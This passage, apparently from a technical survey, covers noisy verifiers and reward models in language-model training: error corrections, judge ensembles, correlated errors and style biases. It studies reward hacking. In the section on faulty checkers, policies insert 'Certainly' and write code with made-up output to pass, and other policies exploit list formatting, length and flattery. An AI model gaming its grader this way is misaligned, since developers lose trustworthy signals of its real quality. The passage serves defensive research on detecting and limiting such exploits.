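Besides random assignment, this method relies on two assumptions. The short-term outcomes together must capture the treatment's entire effect on the long-term outcome, which is Prentice's criterion applied to a set of surrogates instead of one. The link between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in both datasets. Using several surrogates makes the first assumption more plausible. For example, if a job-training scheme works partly through hours and partly through wages, the index needs to include both. Data from the short experiment can't confirm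 the first assumption, but the paper derives limits on how large the bias could be.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results were already known. Using a year and a half of employment data, the index accurately predicted the programme's effect on employment over nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. However, the test covered only one programme, and its effects were steady. Like the metrics chosen from past experiments, the index reflects how people behaved before anyone had a reason to raise it.

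### Correcting a cheap judge's average

Often a developer wants only an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are right. A judge can grade every answer, but may be too generous, while experts can grade only a few. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. Experts grade a random sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's average on everything:

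estimate = judge's average on all answers − (judge's average on the sample − experts' average on the sample).

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 400 that experts also grade, the judge passes 80% and the experts pass 71%. The judge therefore overstates the pass rate by 9 points, and the corrected estimate is 73%. The gain in precision depends on how often the judge and experts agree. If the judge wrongly passed 44 of the 400 and wrongly failed 8, the standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for the experts' grades alone, so the corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 640 expert grades.

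If the sample is random, the estimate stays unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge saves few expert labels. With unlimited judge scores, weighted optimally, the number of expert labels needed is 1 − ρ² times the number needed without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Halving the number of labels therefore requires a correlation of about 0.71.

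Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it is grading, correcting its scores with ground-truth labels cannot save more than half the labels. The savings in their experiments were smaller. This limit matters to anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge, because when the two disagree, the judge is often wrong.

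The correction also doesn't change individual scores. A developer learns that the judge's scores are 9 points too high on average, but not which answers it wrongly passed, so the method can help evaluate a policy but can't correct the rewards used to train it.

### How noise weakens a pass-or-fail reward

Training needs a reward for each answer. Suppose a verifier makes its mistakes at random, at the rates FP and FN. A right answer earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, and a wrong answer with probability FP, so the average advantage of being right is

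J = 1 − FP − FN.

Statisticians call the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers Youden's index, or J (unrelated to the expected rewards J_P and J_T). With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so J is 0.7. When GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, it removes the 0.1 common to all answers, which leaves a signal 70% as large as a perfect verifier's.

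Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to learning under GRPO. In their simplest model, the probability w of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, by which GRPO divides. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise only makes this slower. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens, and if it is below zero, the model learns to be wrong.

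To test the prediction, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped test verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
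| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts. The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning has less support, because no noisy run caught up with the clean one in the time available, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the curves would have ended. Under their theory, the claim also fails once training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The model then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty, and weakening that effect makes the final model worse however long training lasts.

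At the same J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and the paper calls them especially dangerous. Its formula suggests that, for random errors, this holds only on hard tasks, where the model gets most answers wrong. There, a verifier with many false positives gives rewards that vary a lot, so σ is large and learning is slow. At this model's starting accuracy, learning should go more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. Once the model is right more than half the time, the order reverses, so false negatives slow learning more on easy tasks.

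### Correcting the reward for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can try to undo the noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

(r − FP) / (1 − FP − FN).

If a verifier passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. The corrected reward is then 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 for a pass and −0.1/0.7 = −0.14 for a fail. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its corrected reward averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages match the rewards a perfect verifier would give. When J is close to zero, however, dividing by it makes individual rewards vary widely, and overestimating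 the error rates makes this worse.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate. It gives every pass a weight of FN and every fail a weight of FN − 1, here +0.2 and −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore directly lowers the probability of only the wrong answers, and right answers become more likely because the probabilities must sum to one. In tests with a true false negative rate of 20%, guesses from 10% to 30% gave similar results.

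To estimate the false negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose a rule-based checker accepts 300 answers and rejects 700, and the model rechecks 70 of the rejections and overturns 10. That implies about 100 wrongly rejected answers out of 400 correct ones, or a rate of 25%. The estimate assumes that all of the checker's acceptances and the model's reversals are correct.

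With real checkers, this procedure and the forward correction raised four models' average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Accepting the second model's reversals without the correction produced lower average scores than the uncorrected checker for three of the four models.

It is less clear why the correction helps. If the errors are random and J is positive, the uncorrected reward still points in the right direction on average, only more weakly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, by Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), therefore describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Cai and colleagues also have to apply the correction after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel the backward version exactly. Their corrected and uncorrected runs therefore differ in more than how they treat noise.

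One of their experiments went beyond purely random noise. The false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, and the same answer to a question always got the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered the model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, a drop that J alone would not have predicted, since it was positive for every format. Training with the forward correction raised the score to 31.9%.

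### Why noise can seem both harmless and destructive

Several studies have found that training tolerates a lot of noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the results of unit tests at various rates. The best average reward during training was 0.892 with false positive and false negative rates both at 5%, 0.899 at 15%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. These are peaks from single runs, which make noisy training look better than it is, and the researchers warn that their comparisons do not show whether false positives or false negatives are worse in general.

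Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, so that the model earned a reward on those questions only for wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without noise, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey. J averages 0.2 in that experiment, so the theory predicts slower learning. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions, which the theory does not predict. Another study in the survey found losses from random flips ranging from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its models trained for a fixed time with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, and without a standard limit on the size of updates, which may account for part of the losses.

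In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute a related finding that models learn almost as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. They found that the data, supposedly all wrong, contained right answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of such labels were correct, because the original answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. After Zhu and Kang removed these, models trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks than models trained on clean data. In a task that turns questions into database queries, annotators' real mistakes lowered accuracy by 5–12%. Improved training algorithms did not recover the loss, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

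Both sets of results can hold because they involve different kinds of error. If a verifier flips verdicts at random, right answers to each question still receive more reward than wrong ones over many attempts. But an error in the answer key makes one particular wrong answer pass every time and the right one always fail, so further attempts only reinforce the mistake. Zhu and Kang took their wrong labels from the model's own errors, so the labels rewarded mistakes it was already inclined to make. Lv's reversed questions rewarded all wrong answers alike, so they taught no particular mistake, and the other 60% of questions outweighed them.

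The titles also make the disagreement look larger than it is. According to the survey, wrong labels lowered the performance of Zhu and Kang's models by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. A developer whose answer key is 10% wrong should expect a modest loss that more training will not remove, and should correct the key rather than the reward.

Some apparent tolerance of noise may have nothing to do with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The cause is still disputed, but the model may have seen the problems before, since it could complete more than half of them from partial text. The gains mostly did not appear in other model families. A noise experiment on this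 model and this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good enough.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, and deliberately introduced faults into the checker. The "python" experiment mentioned earlier is one of theirs. The table shows how often each model answered correctly after up to 500 steps.

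| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
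| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors did limited damage, even at a rate of 50%. Systematic false negatives also did little damage, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both could then improve at arithmetic.

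Systematic false positives were worse, and the extent of the harm depended on what the model did to trigger them. To earn the "Certainly" reward, the model put the word in front of its ordinary working. Soon nearly every answer passed, which left no differences in reward to learn from, and the model stopped improving. For the "python" reward, it wrote code and made up the output, because nothing ran the code. Training reinforced this until the model could no longer do the task.

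Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with conditional advantage, which is how much better or worse answers containing the trigger truly are than their group, on average. They tested this on dozens of three-word phrases, with one training run for each. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers, and those answers were better than average. When it was rewarded, accuracy plateaued at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but the answers containing it were worse than average. The model learned to repeat the prompt, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" also appeared in worse answers, but in only 5.9% of all answers. It disappeared before the model could exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

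The initial error rate would not have distinguished these cases. In another test, the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, not both. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed but led to worse results, probably because it consistently pushed the model towards guessing too high or too low. A developer who finds a false positive should therefore ask how often the current policy triggers it, and whether the answers that trigger it are otherwise good or bad. The developer can measure both before training, on a sample with trusted checks. These measurements apply only to that policy, though. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so that fault did not harm it.

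Occasionally using a correct verifier helped, but how often it was needed depended on the fault. Using one at every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays. The "python" fault still caused a collapse at that rate, and preventing it required a correct verifier at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty verifier then passed everything, so all the useful learning came from the steps with the correct one.

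With 256 answers per step, collecting trusted grades at every tenth step of a 500-step run requires 12,800 grades, and collecting them at every second step requires 64,000. Few developers could pay experts for that many. The experiment also covers only one arithmetic task, with faults the researchers planted, though the pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter model.

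## Combining several measures

Trusted grades for every answer are too expensive, but developers can often afford additional, cheaper measures. A developer might score each answer with five judges and average the results. If only one judge overrates headings, adding them raises a policy's score by a fifth as much as it would under that judge alone. Averaging does not help with shared errors, which several judges make on the same answer.

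### How much averaging helps

Suppose that m judges score an answer, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the summed errors is the m separate variances plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides the sum by m and therefore its variance by m², which gives

variance of the average error = σ²(1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m).

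For five judges with independent errors, this is 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.6σ². The average of k independent judges has a variance of σ²/k, so the five correlated judges are worth only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent ones. In general,

effective number of judges = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Adding judges shrinks the 1/m term, but the variance stays above ρσ². At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 0.5σ², so even a very large panel does no better than two independent judges. The average of ten such judges has a variance of 0.55σ², the same as the average of two judges with a correlation of 0.1.

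Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive a limit on how much the winner's score in best-of-n overstates its quality. If the error in the judges' average score is normally distributed with variance v, the overstatement is at most √(2v ln n) on average. For the best of 64 answers, this limit is about 2.9σ with one judge and 2.2σ with the five correlated judges, where σ is the standard deviation of a single judge's error. The limit excludes any error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, since that cannot change which answer wins.

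The limit is loose because it allows for the winner being the answer with the largest error. Suppose instead that true quality also varies normally, with variance σ². The winner's score then overstates its quality by about 1.7σ with one judge and 1.1σ with five. Averaging the five judges' scores reduces this overstatement more than it improves the winner's true quality, which rises only from about 1.7σ to 1.9σ above average.

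### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose a phrase inflates the score from one of three judges, so that a poor answer containing it scores 9, 3 and 3, while a better answer scores 4, 4 and 4. Ranking by the mean puts the poor answer ahead, 5 to 4, because the one inflated score outweighs the two low ones. The better answer is ahead, 4 to 3, if answers are ranked by their minimum score instead. To raise the poor answer's minimum above 4, a policy would have to increase the other two judges' scores as well.

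A compromise is to take the mean and subtract a penalty for disagreement, usually the variance of the scores multiplied by a number λ. The poor answer's scores have a mean of 5 and a variance of 8. If λ is 0.1, it gets 4.2 points and still wins, but if λ is 0.25, it gets 3 points and loses.

Developers can also combine reward models by averaging their weights, the numbers learned in training, rather than their scores. This produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals.

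| Rule | Score for (9, 3, 3) | Score for (4, 4, 4) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | Errors mostly cancel, and no judge is badly fooled |
| Minimum | 3 | 4 | At least one judge does not overrate the answer, and all use the same scale |
| Mean minus 0.25 × variance | 3 | 4 | Judges disagree where they are wrong |
| Averaged weights | Depends on the models | Depends on the models | The models' weights are compatible, and their errors differ |

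Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the first three rules are closely related. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training against a reward model.) They treat the scores as a sample of what the reward might be and combine them as

−β log(average of e^(−score/β)),

where a smaller β means more caution. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. For the scores 9, 3 and 3, the formula gives 4.6 when β is 10 and 3.4 when β is 1. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it reduces exactly to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

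Scores from a few judges may be far from normally distributed, and the penalty can then be too large. With λ at 0.5, the poor answer gets a combined score of 1, lower than any judge gave it. Five scores are also too few to estimate a variance well, since the typical error is about 71% of the true value. Hahami and colleagues give a theoretical argument and report no training runs.

Taking the minimum score protects against one fooled judge, but it is sensitive to noise. If five judges have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the lowest score is on average 1.16σ below the true one. This doesn't change the ranking if every answer's score drops equally. But the minimum's variance is 0.45σ², more than twice the mean's 0.2σ², so it ranks answers less reliably. It also penalizes answers that are hard to score. If the errors on an unusual answer are twice as large,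 its lowest score is on average 2.3σ too low, and it may rank below a worse but more familiar answer. One judge's mistake can also ruin a good answer's score. If a formatting bug makes one judge give a 2 to an answer that the others give a 9, the minimum ranks it below an answer that every judge gives a 4.

Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores also requires a common scale, which the models don't automatically share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to all its scores for one prompt would not change any of its predictions. If one model's scores are 5 points lower than the others' on some prompt, its score may be the minimum for every answer to that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a training term that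 pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Averaging weights works only if the models are compatible. *Rewarded soups* (2023) works from the hypothesis that blending the weights of models that start from the same pretrained model performs at least as well as the same blend of their separate results. It stresses that this depends on a good shared starting point. The merged model also gives a single score, so a developer can no longer see where the original models disagreed.

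### Early experiments with ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same job and whose outputs are combined. The first results for ensembles of reward models were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the target. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained five smaller reward models on those labels, using different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and kept the one with the highest combined score from the ensemble.

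The target score did not decline as n grew when the ensemble used the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but with the mean it eventually fell if the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final target scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for leaving the reference policy. A single reward model needed this policy penalty to be 20 times as large, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

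The design favoured ensembles. Apart from the random reversals, the labels came from the target itself, so the five models could not learn a bias that human annotators share.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks, and their results were more mixed. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. But on the two preference tasks, reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

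Combining reward models helped more when they differed in pretraining as well as in final training. On a summarisation task with the largest models, best-of-n selection produced summaries that beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that differed only in final training, and 90% with the mean of five that also differed in pretraining. A bigger reward model trained on the same preferences scored the summaries, so all three figures may be too high. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, though it slightly beat the mean for the smaller models on summarisation.

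None of the ensembles stopped the policy from exploiting errors that all the members made. In the assistant task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, around 50% of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training made the policy's answers very different from anything in the reward models' data, and that all the models were wrong about these answers in the same direction.

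In 2024 Ramé and colleagues introduced WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models so that only one model has to run. Later researchers have used it as a standard comparison. For example, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) averaged six models for WARM and used five for each of the score-based rules. But WARM's models have to share their pretraining, so it cannot use the diversity that comes from pretraining models separately, which helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

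In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) compared WARM and the three score-based rules with their own method, which copies parts of one reward model, trains the copies and averages their weights. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, their merged model generally did best when each word used four or six of the copies during the reward model's training. The scores came from a larger reward model that was trained on the same preferences and may share the merged model's errors. The choice among score-based rules mattered little on one of their accuracy tests, where the mean, minimum and penalty picked the more helpful answer 55.0%, 54.8% and 54.6% of the time.

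### Why agreement cannot reveal shared error

If three judges all give an answer 8, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and contain something that makes all three overrate it by 3 points. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can distinguish these cases. In the earlier equation P = T + E, adding any amount to T and subtracting it from every judge's E leaves all the scores unchanged.

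More disagreement can even be a good sign. Suppose each judge's error has a shared part with variance S and a separate part with variance U. Then

variance of the average error = S + U/m

average disagreement = U(m − 1)/m,

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for the same answer. Take five judges whose errors each have a total variance of 1. If the errors are entirely separate, the average error has a variance of 0.2 and disagreement averages 0.8. If half the variance is shared, the average error has a variance of 0.6 and disagreement averages only 0.4. The second panel agrees more but is less reliable.

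Penalizing answers that judges disagree about guards against an error by one judge but not against an error they all share. Using the lowest score has the same weakness, because if every judge overrates an answer, the lowest score is too high as well. Disagreement can still show which answers deserve a closer look. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong. But a developer who sends only those answers to experts will miss the wrong answers that every judge rates highly.

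### Noise in the trusted check

To find shared error, a developer needs a measurement from outside the panel, such as expert grades on a sample. But the experts' own mistakes can look like shared error. If an expert marks an answer 2 points too low, every judge that scored it correctly will seem to have overrated it by 2.

Suppose the errors of five judges and the expert are all independent, each with a variance of 1. The developer estimates each judge's error by subtracting the expert's grade from the judge's score. Each estimated error then has a variance of 2, and any two have a covariance of 1, because both contain the expert's error. The judges' errors therefore appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the developer would conclude that the panel is worth 1.7 independent judges when it is worth five. The developer can't detect this mistake from how much the judges disagree, because their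 disagreement doesn't depend on the expert.

Afrin and Shihab address this problem by adding a second trusted check. The developer measures the panel's average error on each answer against each check, then calculates the covariance of the two sets of measurements. The noise in one check is unrelated to the noise in the other, so it does not contribute to the covariance, which leaves the true variance of the panel's error. In a simulation where that variance was 0.625, a single check with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such checks gave 0.623.

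This works only if each check's errors average zero and are independent of both the other check's errors and the judges'. If two experts share a misconception that the judges don't have, the method will count it as the judges' error. If the experts and the judges all overrate long answers by the same amount, the error cancels out and the panel looks better than it is. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend checks that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a judge from outside the panel.

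Such pairs are hard to find for open-ended work. Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different families as checks. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders. So far the two-check method has worked only in simulation. Afrin and Shihab also derived a guaranteed limit on how much the winner's score is overstated, but with 80 pairs of mathematics answers that limit was no tighter than the scoring scale itself. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs.

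### What audits of real panels found

In one of Afrin and Shihab's audits, four reward models from three families had such correlated errors that they were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. The audit measured those errors against another reward model, whose own noise may account for part of the correlation. When selecting the best of 32 answers, using four judges instead of one reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's score by 33% for one policy and 46% for another, but the quality lost by not picking the best answer fell by only 10% and 16%. As in the calculation for 64 answers, the scores improved more than the choices did. However, Afrin and Shihab tested only one four-judge panel, so which judges are added may matter as much as how many.

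A second audit avoided the noisy check by using mathematics problems with known answers. A small model that was right only about 3% of the time produced 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was right. Choosing the answer with the best mean score gave a right answer to 12 problems, while using the minimum score or the disagreement penalty gave 13 each. Using only the reward model that had seemed best on separate problems gave 9. The differences between these methods are small enough to be due to chance. Averaged across all possible panels, five reward models picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

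Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, audited a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In two datasets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, they chose the likelier explanation of a situation. These three datasets had 100 human labels per item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The fourth, RewardBench, contains pairs of answers to a prompt, one of which is known to be better. Kohli took the judges' majority vote on each item and calculated how accurate the vote would have been if their errors had been independent.

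| Dataset | Effective votes from nine judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Answer pairs (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and five were equivalent to about 2.0. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

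The majority vote did beat the nine judges' average of about 67.5% on MNLI. According to Kohli, earlier work that favoured panels used that comparison. To do better with the best single judge, a developer has to know which one it is. That requires trusted labels, and with only a small set of them the developer may pick the wrong judge.

Using different companies' models did little to reduce shared error. The correlation between judges' errors averaged 0.39 for judges from different families and about 0.44 for judges from the same family. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. More elaborate voting rules also barely helped. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items and estimating their error rates from their pattern of votes, but this closed at most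 11% of the gap between the majority vote's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

Some of this correlation could come from the labels. Where people disagree about an item, the most common label may be debatable, and the judges who reject it will all seem to make the same error. Kohli checked this on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. The effective number rose only to 2.7, so ambiguous labels explain little of the shortfall. The audit does not cover long answers or code, and its judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer panels may differ.

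At a correlation of 0.39, adding judges would never raise the effective number above 2.6. Halving the correlation to 0.20 would raise it to 3.5 with the same nine judges. Kohli suggests trying models with different architectures, specialised training, or panels that include people, but has not tested whether any of these would lower the correlation that far.

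## Making learned graders harder to exploit

Adding more reward models or judges does not remove an error they all share, so developers also need to fix the graders themselves. Many of these errors concern style. A policy can raise its score by writing longer, more confident or more heavily formatted answers, even if the answers are no better.

### How style enters the score

Any feature that is more common in the preferred answers in a reward model's training pairs helps the model predict people's choices. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such features in 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train many open-source reward models. When only one of the two answers contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used only this feature would predict those choices best by scoring the answer with the list ln(0.655/0.345),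 or 0.64 points, higher.

This does little harm while lists correlate with quality, as they would if careful writers both organise their answers and check their facts. But a policy can add a list to any answer. Once all its answers contain one, a list is no longer evidence of quality, yet an answer without one still scores 0.64 points lower. Wang and colleagues argue that optimisation amplifies such features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning.

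To separate the effects of style and quality, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature, then rewrite the results to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that other traces of rewriting would appear in both. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and people judged 100 pairs for each. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of people on an average of 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Language-model judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

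Policies find some biases faster than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested judges with eight planted biases. Gupta and Joshi report that policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task.

### Changing the training pairs

One repair is to add training pairs in which the worse answer has the attractive style. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench barely changed.

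Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. These two increases occurred because the original reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. The new pairs show a feature only in losing answers, so they can teach a reward model that the feature is bad when it is merely irrelevant. Developers should therefore measure each bias before correcting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the repaired models on fixed pairs of answers but did not train a policy against these models.

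Another kind of added pair matches an answer to the question with an answer to a different question. The second answer may be just as long and well formatted, so the reward model has to use the question to pick the better one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes this as effective, but the researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy to produce answers that fool the reward model. They then added these answers to the reward model's training data. This can find exploits that nobody anticipated, and the researchers report that the retrained reward models were harder to game and led to better policies.

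*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training to harden reward models, then used them to train policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters. These policies tended to stay closer to the reference policy than those trained against the original reward models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The judge may share some errors with the reward models, so its preference is weaker evidence than a human comparison would be.

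### Changing what the score can depend on

Developers can also try to remove the influence of length from the score. In 2024 Chen and colleagues introduced ODIN, a reward model with two scoring layers. Training pushes the first layer's score to correlate with length and discourages any correlation between length and the second layer's score. The developer then discards the first layer and trains the policy on the second layer's score.

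Longer answers are sometimes better, so removing everything that correlates with length also removes deserved credit. Suppose scores rise by 0.5 points with each extra 100 words, of which 0.3 points reflect useful content and 0.2 are bias. Removing all 0.5 points would cause an answer that needs 200 extra words to explain an important exception to lose 0.6 points it deserved. Comparing an answer's score with that of a version padded without adding content can provide a separate estimate of the 0.2 points of bias.

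InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), does not need a list of suspect features. It compresses each answer into a summary Z before scoring it, and trains the summary to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. In the usual form of this idea, training maximises

I(Z; preference) − β I(Z; answer),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and a larger β forces more compression. The researchers found that gamed answers stood out in the compressed space as outliers, far from the answers that the policy gave before reinforcement learning. However, compression removes only features that do not help to predict preferences. If people chose answers with lists 65.5% of the time, the presence of a list is useful information and may well survive.

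A grader's accuracy also depends on how its instructions are worded. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) raised a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 64.3% to 73.0% by telling it what to assess, and to 75.5% by also averaging over several instructions and random variations of the scoring layer. Like other ensembles, this averaging does not remove errors that recur under every instruction.

### Editing the scoring layer

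Retraining a reward model for every new exploit is expensive. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, instead change only its last layer, which turns a long list of numbers describing the answer, h, into a score by multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. They collect pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed answer above a good one, and average the difference between the two descriptions. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. If w is the list of weights and Pw is the part of it that lies along those directions, the edited weights are

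w − αPw.

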